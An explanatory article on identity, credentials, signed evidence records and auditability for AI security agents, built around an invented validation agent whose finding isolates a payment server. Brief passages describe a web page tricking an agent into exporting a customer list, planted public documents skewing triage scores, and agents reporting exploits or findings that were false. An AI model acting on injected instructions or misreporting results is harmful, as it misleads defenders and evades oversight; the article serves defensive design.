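# Identity, credentials and accountability for AI agents whose evidence drives security decisions

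## Agents, evidence and security decisions: the basic concepts

In computer security, agent identity is the set of methods an organisation uses to register an AI agent, give it revocable credentials, and trace work back to it. Most of these methods come from access control, the older practice of deciding which people and programs may use which machines and files. The methods now have to do more, because AI agents test whether software flaws are real, find new flaws and sort through alarms, and people and automated rules act on the results. When one of those actions is a mistake, someone has to work out where the evidence came from and who is accountable for it.

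A *security decision* is a choice to patch, block, isolate, publish or release, made by either a person or an automated rule. An *agentic producer* is any AI agent whose output serves as evidence in such a decision, even if the agent can take no action itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes among its possible use cases both agents that take security actions and agents that only recommend them.

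### The work agents do

A large language model on its own takes a prompt and returns a response. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes the loop as follows: the agent observes the current state (such as a tool's output or a piece of code), selects an action such as running a scanner, carries it out and reasons over the result. It may repeat these steps many times before it gives a final output. Everything the agent uses besides the model makes up its *toolchain*: the prompts, the scaffolding (ordinary program code that runs the loop), the scanners, libraries and outside services.

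The most visible part of this work is vulnerability discovery, the search for flaws that nobody has reported yet. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Counts differ a little. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) gives 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-driven search, but that is one company's estimate, and VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's entries to the AI company Anthropic's bug-finding programme. Agents are also starting to search for harder kinds of flaw, such as logic bugs, which are errors in what a program permits and often cause no crash. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried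 four approaches to finding logic bugs and found flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security-chip design Caliptra and eBPF, a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the operating system's core.

A reported flaw may be harmless in a particular system because a firewall blocks access to it or the affected feature is turned off. Exploit validation checks this by attempting the attack. A *validation agent* is an AI agent that tests whether an attacker could exploit a suspected weakness, or whether a fix or defence works. The research system in *AXE* (2026) starts with a suspected type of weakness and its location in a web application's source code. It plans an attack, runs it against a live copy of the application, and uses the response to adjust its next attempt. A working exploit is evidence that the suspected weakness deserves attention.

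Commercial products do something similar on live systems. Qualys' *Meet Agent Val* describes the company's own agent, which selects the few most important flaws and exploits them as an attacker would, but with a harmless check in place of the destructive payload. One such check is a callback, in which the target contacts an outside address if the exploit works. The agent can then apply a patch or a stopgap, such as isolating the machine, and repeat the exploit to see whether it still works.

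That last step is patch testing. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from the security consultancy Mandiant, recommends the same method for program code, which is to rerun the original exploit against the patched version and have an engineer review the change before it is merged. A failed exploit is weaker evidence than a successful one because it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the patch. Researchers have paid less attention to patch testing than to attacks. Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 5 deal with checking patches and 25 with automating simulated attacks.

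Alert triage takes place in security operations centres, where analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. A triage agent examines an alert, searches the surrounding logs and either closes the alert or passes it up. Microsoft's triage agent resolves what it judges to be false alarms and leaves real threats open for an analyst. In *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) report that their company's agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, taking about a minute for each where an analyst typically needs thirty. *REFINE* (2026) tested a triage agent on four kinds of alert in a working industrial centre and found that fixed prompts and rules drift away from the organisation's current priorities. The risk lies mostly in the closed alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable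 SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one may look at a closed alert again, so a wrong dismissal lets an attack continue.

### One finding, from agent to action

In this invented example, a company runs a payment server called pay-03. A scanner flags it because its web software version has a known flaw. At 02:10 the company's validation agent, val-2, picks up the flag, reads the public description of the flaw and sends pay-03 a harmless form of the attack, which should make the server contact an address that val-2 is watching. At 02:14 the contact arrives. Val-2 writes a finding that the flaw on pay-03 is exploitable from the internet. An automated rule reads new findings every minute and isolates any internet-facing server with a confirmed exploit. At 02:15 the rule cuts pay-03 off from the network, and card payments stop before a person has looked at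 any of this.

Only the rule, not val-2, is authorized to isolate a server. This follows Czarniak's advice that AI tools may speed up triage and recommend a response, but containment should run on fixed, pre-tested logic. (The Qualys agent, by contrast, can isolate a server itself.) The separation limits what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do directly, but does much less to limit what it can cause through its reports. Anyone who can write a "confirmed" finding in val-2's name can make the rule isolate any internet-facing server the company owns, even without permission to isolate servers.

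So the company has good reason to treat val-2 as a *principal*, a party that a system can name, authenticate, grant rights to and hold to account. Val-2's *identity* is the name and registered facts that distinguish it from every other party. Here these are "val-2, validation agent, vulnerability team" and the engineer who answers for it. *Authentication* is the check that whoever claims to be val-2 really is. Val-2 passes this check by presenting a *credential*, which is a token, key or certificate that a principal uses to prove its identity or its rights. Val-2's credential is a token that lasts one hour. If the engineer suspects at 02:20 that someone has copied the token, the company can use *revocation*, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires.

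*Authorisation* determines what a principal may do once the system has recognised it. Val-2 may send test traffic to payment servers between one and five in the morning, and it may write findings. Some real schemes store credentials and permissions separately. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that in Microsoft's identity service for agents, a "blueprint" holds the authentication credentials and each agent identity under it holds its own permissions. The drawback is that theft of one blueprint's credentials may expose every agent identity attached to it.

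*Delegation* is a recorded grant by which one principal lets another act for it within stated limits. The engineer delegated to val-2 the right to test payment servers for thirty days, using only harmless payloads. Instead of delegating, a company can lend the agent a person's account. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can give its security agents either a dedicated agent identity or an existing user account, whose access the agent inherits. If val-2 had used the engineer's account, pay-03's own log would show the engineer's name at 02:14 whether the engineer or the agent had launched the attack. Booth and colleagues therefore list telling agents from people among the first aims of their project, which would adapt existing identity standards to agents.

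### Hashes, signatures and the evidence record

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output. Changing one character gives an output that looks unrelated, and in practice nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output. The company can therefore store the hash of val-2's finding and compare it with a fresh hash next year to check whether the finding has changed. Hashes can also link the entries of a log. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, its hash is *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. Editing entry 40 changes *h*₄₀ and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could edit entry 40 and recompute the hashes from *h*₄₀ onward, so a checker needs a copy of a recent hash from somewhere the editor could not reach.

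A public-key signature ties data to the holder of a key. Val-2 has a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anybody may have. To sign a finding, val-2 computes a signature from the finding's hash and its private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the finding, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. This assumes that the mathematics holds and that the private key stayed secret, since a thief who copies it can sign forgeries that pass the check. The finding stays readable after it is signed. The signature identifies only a key, so the company also needs a reliable record that this key belongs to val-2. A certificate is such a record, signed by an authority that the checker already trusts.

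An *attestation* is a signed statement about a fact, such as which software is running or which model an agent used. For example, the machine that hosts val-2 might sign a statement at 02:10 that it is running a program with a given hash. An attestation is only as reliable as its signer, so a statement val-2 signs about its own software is no more reliable than val-2 itself. *Provenance* is the record of which agent, model, tools and inputs produced a finding, and when. An *evidence record* contains the finding, its provenance and a signature that protects both.

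| Part of the evidence record | Content in the pay-03 case |
|---|---|
| Finding | The flaw in the web software on pay-03 is exploitable from the internet |
| Agent | val-2, with the engineer who answers for it |
| Model | Name and exact version of the language model |
| Tools | Prompts, scanner and exploit library, each with its version or hash |
| Inputs | The scanner's flag, the public description of the flaw, the server's responses |
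| Time | 02:10 to 02:14 |
| Signature | val-2's, over all the rows above |

An experiment by Tsegai and colleagues is a good reason to keep the row for tools. They gave one model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, the same 1,247 alerts and the same search tools, and varied how the agent organised its investigation. Across five common designs, the agent dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of real attacks. The share fell to 3.1% in a sixth design, the researchers' own, in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict and another judges the dispute. The 3.1% figure probably makes the design look better than it is, since the researchers built it after studying failures on those same alerts. But even the five common designs differ so widely that an analyst would learn rather little from knowing only that GPT-4.1 dismissed an alert.

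A company can keep its evidence records in a *tamper-evident log*, in which a checker can detect later changes to an entry. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only storage (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained entries, and signed entries, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that wrote them.

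### Three separate questions

Who produced a finding, whether its record is intact, and whether it is true are separate questions, and there can be a problem with any one of them alone. If a thief uses val-2's stolen token to file a finding about pay-03, the record may be intact and the server may even have the flaw, but val-2 did not produce the finding. If val-2 files a correct finding and an administrator who ignored an earlier warning later changes "exploitable" to "not exploitable" in the stored text, the record is no longer the one val-2 wrote. Credentials and signatures address the stolen token, at least once somebody notices the theft, and hashes address the altered record.

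Neither helps if val-2 was wrong. Czarniak warns that an agent's malformed payload can crash an unrelated process, and the agent may then report a success that never happened. Memory errors are easier to confirm, because a crash in the right place is strong evidence. Authorization flaws are harder, since the code seldom contains the business rule they break. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from a search for flaws in the firmware of small devices. An agent found blank, constant keys in the code and reported a hole in the device's Bluetooth encryption. The report was a false alarm, and a valid signature on it would not have revealed the mistake. The agent later revised its finding, and the researchers concluded that it could not pinpoint flaws correctly until people set requirements for validation.

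An exploit can also work and still not matter. Czarniak mentions agents whose exploits target code no outsider can reach, or only work for someone who already has administrator rights. If val-2 had tested pay-03 from inside the company's network, the claim that the exploit worked "from the internet" would have been false even though the callback was real.

Provenance can help indirectly in checking whether a finding is true. A second party with the exact inputs and versions can repeat the test. If the exploit library later turns out to have a bug, the company can identify every finding that depended on it, which it could not do with unsigned reports marked "AI scan".

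### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. The goal is *accountability*, which means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. *Auditability* makes this possible, and means that the surviving records are enough to establish what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible. *Auditing* is the work of going through those records. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, for which they set out formal conditions.

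At nine in the morning, the payments manager asks why no card payment has gone through since 02:15. The auditor's first job is *after-action reconstruction*, which means working out from records what the agents did, in what order and on whose authority. With a full set of records, the auditor can follow the chain from the engineer's grant to val-2, through the exploit library and the finding, to the rule and the order that cut the server off. Someone is responsible for each link. The engineer may have set the limits too wide, the library may have a bug that its maintainers should have fixed, or whoever wrote the rule may have been rash to let one finding stop all payments.

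If the evidence record were missing and only the network log remained, the auditor could still see that the rule isolated pay-03 at 02:15 and had the right to do so, but could never determine whether it had a good reason. An agent that only supplies evidence is easy to overlook in this situation, because another actor issued the last command in the log.

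## The argument against anonymous machine evidence

An agent's finding is anonymous when nothing in its record identifies the agent that produced it. The text may be complete and its hash may match, but a reader cannot tell whether "exploitable" came from val-2, another agent or a stranger with write access. Nobody can then judge how much weight to give the finding in a security decision, and an auditor will later have trouble working out whether the decision was allowed.

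### What an audit verdict contains

Nian and colleagues set out what an auditor's verdict must contain to be defensible. They write it as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, *ν* is the policy result (comply or violate), *r* is the responsible party or chain of parties, and *σ* is whatever protects the record from later changes.

In the pay-03 case, the action is isolating the server. A log entry reading "server isolated" would record the action, but an auditor could not reconstruct it without also knowing which server was isolated and which finding triggered the rule. Context is easier to overlook. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a customer after a policy check has blocked its first draft and a person has approved the second. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an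 attempt to get round the check. Likewise, the auditor would want to know if Val-2 had tried the exploit four times before the callback arrived.

The policy result comes from comparing the action and its context with the company's stated rules. Responsibility usually follows a chain, here from the isolation rule back through val-2 to the engineer. Hashes and signatures protect the record's integrity.

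Nian and colleagues argue that all five elements are necessary because any one can be missing while the other four are present. They offer no formal proof that five are enough, and they accept that future kinds of agent may need more. The case against anonymity depends only on the five being necessary. Removing val-2's name breaks the chain of responsibility and, less obviously, damages the policy result.

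### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

Checking a policy against a record returns comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥). Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Their result does not cover rules that require interpretation, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

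Let *F*π be the set of fields an auditor needs to decide policy π. Let *S*π be the steps of the run whose records could supply those fields, and assume there is at least one. For each step *s*, let *F̂*(*s*; *L*) be the fields about *s* that survive in the record *L*. The proposition is that if some field *f* in *F*π is missing from *F̂*(*s*; *L*) for every step *s* in *S*π, then π(*L*) = ⊥.

Deciding π requires every field in *F*π to appear in at least one of the sets *F̂*(*s*; *L*). The field *f* is in *F*π but in none of those sets, so π is undecidable. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable". In practice, it means that collecting more log entries does not help if they all lack a required field, such as the producer's name.

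Suppose the company that owns pay-03 has five rules, and its findings carry no producer's name.

| Policy | Fields the auditor needs | Result without the producer's name |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate only internet-facing servers | Server, network position | Decidable |
| Act only on findings from registered validation agents | Producer | Undecidable |
| Agents may test payment servers only within the limits of their grant | Producer, target, time | Undecidable |
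| Ignore findings written after the producer's credential was revoked | Producer, time | Undecidable |
| Require two different agents to agree before isolating a second server | Producer of each finding | Undecidable |

The words "every step" in the proposition matter. If a network gateway recorded that val-2's token sent the test traffic at 02:10, the auditor can get the name from that entry and check whether val-2 stayed within its grant. But the entry does not show who wrote the finding four minutes later, so the rule about registered agents remains undecidable.

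The company cannot repair the gap at nine in the morning either. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace, and that a signature added afterwards protects the record only from that moment on. (They did manage to attribute some unlabelled text to the right agents, but only because they had built hidden signals into the agents' output beforehand.)

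One way to avoid this problem is to write policies that never mention the producer of the evidence. An auditor can check whether a rule such as "Isolate any server on which the exploit works" was followed without knowing who the producer was. Whether that would be a sensible rule depends on how much a finding is worth when nobody knows its source.

### Three confirmations, or one confirmation three times

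Suppose an outsider reports a flaw in a company's product, and only 5% of such reports are genuine, so the odds that this one is genuine are 1 to 19. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, has seen roughly that rate. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) puts the genuine share of the project's 2025 submissions at about 5% by early July. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports a later estimate of one in 20 or 30 by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

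Three messages now arrive, each from an agent that says the flaw is real. If such an agent confirms 80% of genuine flaws and 20% of false ones, a confirmation is four times as likely when the flaw is real, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 4. One confirmation gives odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%. Three independent confirmations multiply the original odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 64 to 19, or about 77%.

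If 50 of 1,000 reports are genuine, and an agent confirms 40 of those and 190 of the 950 false ones, then 40 of its 230 confirmations are right, or about 17%. Three independent agents with the same accuracy would all confirm about 26 of the genuine reports and 8 of the false ones. But three copies of one agent that always give the same answer would all confirm the same 40 genuine and 190 false reports, so a report they all confirm would still have about a 17% chance of being genuine.

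Agents are independent if, once it is settled whether the flaw is real, one agent's answer does not change the probability of another's. Different AI models usually fall between independence and copying. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers the same 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under a standard formula from survey sampling, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.39), where *n* is the number of votes, the nine models' votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

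By the same formula, three such models count as about 1.7 independent ones, so together they multiply the odds by roughly 10 instead of 64. An attacker might send three confirmations whether or not the flaw exists, and those would not change the odds at all.

| Source of the three confirmations | Odds multiplied by | Chance the flaw is real, starting from 5% | Starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
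| Three independent agents | 64 | 77% | 92% |
| Three agents with errors as correlated as Kohli measured | about 10 | 35% | 65% |
| Three copies of one agent | 4 | 17% | 41% |
| An attacker who would have sent them anyway | 1 | 5% | 15% |

When messages are anonymous, the recipient sees the same three texts in every row and cannot tell which row applies. Starting from 15% narrows the gap between three independent agents and three copies only from about 60 percentage points to about 50.

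Other work finds that models share their mistakes. In one collection of models studied in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. More accurate models were more correlated, so better agents may not make better cross-checks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. None of these tests involved security findings, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

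The problem itself does carry over. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, ran more than 80 agents on the encryption library OpenSSL. They unanimously endorsed a claim that it contained a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker learn about a secret message from the way software responds to altered copies of it. Ten of the agents had the job of reviewing the claim. If their judgments had been independent and each had multiplied the odds by 4, their agreement would have turned a 5% chance that the flaw was real into odds of about 55,000 to 1 in favour. The flaw did not exist. All the agents had assumed that well-formed padding meant the software had recovered the real key. With an altered message it recovers a wrong key, which fails a later check just as bad padding does, so the attacker sees no difference. A fresh agent disproved the claim by compiling OpenSSL and running three test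 cases.

Agarwal knew which agents had agreed but still made the mistake. Someone who knows the agents' names can discount repeated answers, but still has to do it. Using a different developer's model seems to help somewhat. In Agarwal's work on libfuse, a library for building file systems, such a model found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the first family of models had approved. One person ran the project without controlled comparisons, so it is hard to know how much the change of model contributed.

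Reports under separate human names may not be independent either. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page warns that bugs found with AI tend to reach the security team from several researchers at once, often on the same day. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who sees such duplicates daily on the kernel's security list and says most of the reports are now correct. A duplicate may therefore be correct but add much less evidence than a second researcher's name would suggest. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, makes the same point about two models that share prompts, tools, data sources and organisational incentives, and calls the result redundancy. A useful record must therefore identify the model and toolchain as well as the agent.

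### Planted public evidence

Some triage systems also read public material such as advisories, exploit archives and forum posts. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes one that ranks new flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them. For each flaw, the system selects a few public documents, calculates a risk score and attaches a certificate listing the documents it used.

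Alpay and Alpay warn that someone who publishes plausible discussion or exploit code could raise a flaw's apparent risk, drawing defenders towards one that hardly matters, or lower it, leaving a dangerous one unpatched for longer. They did not test such an attack, but they found that two documents per flaw captured most of the benefit of reading more, which suggests that an attacker might not have to plant many.

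Alpay and Alpay's system ignores documents dated after the moment of decision. This limits when a planted document can have an effect, but it does not establish who wrote the document. They advise defenders to weigh evidence by its provenance and by agreement between independent kinds of source, not by its volume. A score that rests on one kind of source should arouse suspicion. Their sample certificate, for a flaw in a VMware product, lists three documents from the US National Vulnerability Database and two from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. They treat the advisories and the HackerOne threads as two independent channels, whereas a simple count of documents would give five pieces of evidence.

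### Error rates and recalls

The corroboration calculation took the factor of 4 as known. For a real agent, someone has to estimate it by collecting the agent's past findings, checking them and counting the mistakes. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) provides such a record for a named scanner. Of its 45 findings, the curl team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. The vulnerability rate was therefore 11%, although with so few findings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. The next batch will carry the same scanner's name, so its results can be added to these and will narrow that range.

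If agents submit findings anonymously, a company can only measure the average share that are genuine. Suppose two agents each submit 100 findings, and 30 of the first agent's and 2 of the second's are genuine. The average is 16%, and the person sorting the findings will give the first agent's too little attention and the second's far too much.

Recording a producer's name also allows recalls, just as recording a library's version does when the library turns out to have a bug. If the company learns in June that val-2's callback listener had been counting visits from an unrelated monitoring program as successful exploits, it can withdraw val-2's findings from the affected months and repeat only those tests. Dykstra suggests measuring "invalidation latency", the time a system takes to notice that earlier conclusions no longer hold. An auditor can test this by deliberately changing a dependency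 or a tool's permissions and watching which claims the system flags. The system can identify the affected claims only if it has recorded what each claim depended on.

### Objection: a reproducible proof needs no author

The OpenSSL episode also supports accepting anonymous evidence. The opinions of more than 80 agents did not reliably settle the question, but one test did, and it would have been just as good if nobody had known who wrote it. The curl project now works in much the same way. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16% by April and that almost every report involved AI. He says reporters rarely name the tool or model, "and really, we don't care". That is reasonable for maintainers who know the code and check each report before acting. Anonymity mainly takes up their time, though they may have little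 to spare because reports are arriving at about double the 2025 rate.

The objection holds only where somebody reproduces the attached proof before acting on it. Brockmeier describes a report that curl received in May 2025 with exploit code, setup instructions and the output of a debugger session. The function it named did not exist and the session was fake, but the report looked credible enough that Stenberg spent a good deal of time on it. The rule that isolated pay-03 would not have caught such a fake, because it reads findings without reproducing them.

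A company could stop many fabrications by making the rule rerun each exploit first, but this would not catch a faulty exploit test. One of Agarwal's tests on the encryption library wolfSSL appeared to detect a leak of secret data but was detecting its own calculation, so rerunning it would have given the same wrong answer.

Many findings also include nothing that a reader can rerun. "This alert is harmless", "the patch works" and "this flaw is not exploitable" all mean that an agent looked for something and did not find it, so their value depends on how well the agent looked. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a real flaw in the colour-management library lcms2 because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB to trigger it. An agent with different instructions later found a 4.8 KB trigger. Readers must judge negative findings like these mostly by which agent produced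 them and its record of missed flaws.

### Objection: anonymity protects human researchers

People who report flaws sometimes have good reason to hide their names, for example if an employer or a software vendor might retaliate. The argument so far is for disclosing which agent, model and tools produced a finding, and a researcher can do that under a pseudonym. Alpay and Alpay follow this approach in practice. They recommend weighing evidence by provenance, but they also work with pseudonymous forum authors and discourage attempts to identify them.

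The objection does hold when the toolchain is unusual enough to identify its owner. If a researcher has used a home-made scanner once under their real name, its hash in a later anonymous report links that report to them. A coordinator could keep such details private and tell others only whether two reports shared a toolchain, but the researcher would have to trust the coordinator.

Pseudonyms also have to last long enough for recipients to learn from their track records. Stenberg tried banning people who sent curl bad AI reports, but found that they could open a new account the next day. He also added a form requiring reporters to declare any AI use, and Brockmeier writes that it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they used AI. Two years of good findings make a pseudonym valuable and give its holder a reason to protect it. Recipients can learn almost nothing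 from a new pseudonym, so a human needs to check its findings before they trigger anything.

### Objection: naming an agent can expose its user

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses this problem after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but worries that fixed identifiers would let different services piece together one person's activities. An agent's request can reveal more than a web visit does, because someone might ask the agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

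Within its own company, val-2 exposes very little, because the company is its user and already knows which software it runs. But if val-2 reports flaws to several software makers at other companies under one fixed name, anyone who collects those reports learns which products the company uses and perhaps which ones it has not yet patched.

Flanagan notes that an agent can show that it has authority to act without revealing who gave it that authority. Val-2 could go further and use a different name with each software maker, while the company keeps the list that connects them. This protects the company but brings back the problem of copies. Two software makers who compared reports would see two names and might count one agent's evidence as two confirmations. Stating the model and main tools would reduce this confusion but not remove it. The objection is right here, and a company has to give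 up some privacy or some ability to detect repeated evidence. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict between detailed audit records and privacy laws that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, but leave it unresolved.

### Objection: a name without a liable owner settles nothing

When a colleague signs off a change, others can question them, and the signature carries professional and legal duties. Dykstra observes that nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the surrounding system assigns that responsibility. To act accountably on systems that no one fully understands, Dykstra therefore requires an assigned person or role to accept the evidence, answer challenges to it and take on the remaining uncertainty. A register that lists val-2 and no engineer does not meet that requirement.

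Even a log that correctly identifies an agent can leave an auditor unable to find the person behind its action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent A that passes a task to agent B, which uses an outside add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log correctly records B as the caller but omits that A started the task and that the system chose the add-on while running, so the auditor cannot trace the call back to a person.

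The objection is right about accountability, but it goes too far in saying that a name without an owner establishes nothing. A company can measure error rates and recall results as long as the name stays the same. If val-2's engineer had left in March and nobody had taken over, the company could still find and retest every result from the faulty listener in June. It would have much more trouble saying who had been responsible for noticing the fault.

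## Designs for agent identity and delegated authority

Before a company can register val-2, it has to decide what the name refers to. Val-2 is a language model with certain prompts and tools, but the company may run three copies of it at once, and the vulnerability team may use the name for a service whose model has changed several times. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the configured agent and the running process, and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions.

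### What an agent's name refers to

If val-2's finding about pay-03 turns out to be false, the auditor's options depend on what the name in the record refers to.

| The name refers to | In the pay-03 case | What the auditor learns | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | One exact version of the language model | Which other agents may share the fault | Who ran it, and with which prompts and tools |
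| A configured agent | That model with val-2's prompts, tools and permissions | Which setup to retest | Which copy wrote the finding |
| A running instance | The process that started at 01:55 on one machine | Whose memory and inputs to examine | Whether other copies have the same fault |
| A deployment | The validation service that the vulnerability team runs | Which team answers for it | Which version was running that night |

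A model's name does little to identify who is responsible, since thousands of unrelated customers may use the same version. A deployment's name identifies the team but doesn't show when the configuration changes. If the engineer rewrites val-2's prompts in March, the name stays the same, and an error rate calculated over the whole year combines results from two rather different agents. The company could instead derive the name from a hash of the configuration, but then every small edit would create a new agent with no track record. It is better to record a stable name for the deployment, a hash for the configuration and a number for the instance.

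The word "workload", the usual term for running software in this field, is ambiguous. For Otsuka and colleagues, workload identity identifies one specific execution. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. Under this definition, all three copies of val-2 could share one name. That works for access control because the copies have the same rights, and it stops anyone from counting them as three witnesses. But the auditor would need more than the shared name to find the process that made the mistake. Flanagan reports that two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) discussed this confusion between software and its instances at a joint session in San Francisco.

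*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which predates these drafts, proposed attaching identifiers to instances, such as a single chat session, and linking each identifier to information about the system behind it. The paper compared these to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out one plane and also lead to facts about other planes of the same type. One reason for the proposal was that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident.

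### Workload identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for naming workloads and giving them credentials. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, which covers the systems that rely on one issuing authority, and a path within it. Val-2's could be `spiffe://company.example/validation/val-2`. Anyone can type that name, so val-2 also needs a way to prove that the name is its own:

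1. An administrator registers a rule that only a program with a certain hash, running under the vulnerability team's cloud account, may use the name.
2. At 01:55 the company starts val-2, which has no password or key yet. Val-2 asks an issuing service for an identity.
3. The service does not rely on what val-2 claims to be. It gets the program's hash and account from the operating system and the cloud platform, and compares them with the rule.
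4. If they match, val-2 receives a private key and a certificate that ties the corresponding public key to its name. The certificate expires within hours, and val-2 must pass the check again to renew it.
5. When val-2 connects to the findings database, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the check that a browser makes on a website.

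The engineer never has to store a long-lived password where val-2 can read it, so there is none to steal. The check in step 3 can be as strict as the organisation likes. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that riskier deployments may require several independent signals, which could include evidence from security hardware as well as the program's hash.

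Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". If val-2 loads its prompts from a file after the check, someone could change that file and the certificate would remain valid. If val-2 sends its questions to a language model on an outside developer's servers, the company's issuing service cannot inspect that model.

Mutual TLS also works less well in large networks, which often put a proxy between two programs. The proxy ends one encrypted connection and starts another, so the findings database receives the proxy's certificate instead of val-2's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing the individual request in such cases. Val-2 can sign either a short token containing the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, or parts of the request itself, including a hash of its content. The second method ties val-2's key to the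 text of the finding, which would have filled the gap in the pay-03 log between the test at 02:10 and the finding at 02:14. The company would have to keep the signature with the finding, though, so that the auditor could check it without relying on the database's word.

A SPIFFE name means little outside the company that issued it, because other companies have no reason to trust that company's issuing service. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a draft with authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, addresses this for agents that run on a shared platform. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns, so nobody can later mistake a retired agent's findings for its successor's. It also signs a statement naming only that agent, which the agent presents to another organisation's server. An administrator has to configure that server only once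 to trust the platform. If val-2 ran on such a platform, it could open a ticket in a software maker's bug tracker under its own name without anyone there first creating an account for it.

The proposal covers only agents that act on their own behalf. It has no formal standing at the IETF, but Anthropic now offers beta support for it, according to *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026).

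### Delegation tokens

Val-2's certificate does not show who authorised val-2's attack on a payment server. OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" screens, was built for questions like this. An *authorisation server* checks what a person has approved and issues an access token, and the service that receives the token uses it to decide what to allow.

Giving the agent the engineer's own token is easy, but it hides the agent from the logs, just as a borrowed user account does. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of a web page tricking such an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. Every log would show an employee running a legitimate export.

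OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693, published in 2020) lets one token carry both identities. Val-2 sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing the engineer's grant and one proving that it is val-2, and asks for a new token to use at pay-03. The server checks both and issues a token whose "sub" (subject) field identifies the engineer and whose "act" (actor) field identifies val-2.

Now suppose val-2 hands the actual sending of test traffic to a helper agent, probe-7. Probe-7 makes a second exchange, using val-2's new token and its own credential. Leaving out the expiry time and the signature, the result looks like this:

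```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "pay-03",
  "scope": "test:harmless",
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "probe-7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "val-2"
    }
  }
}
```

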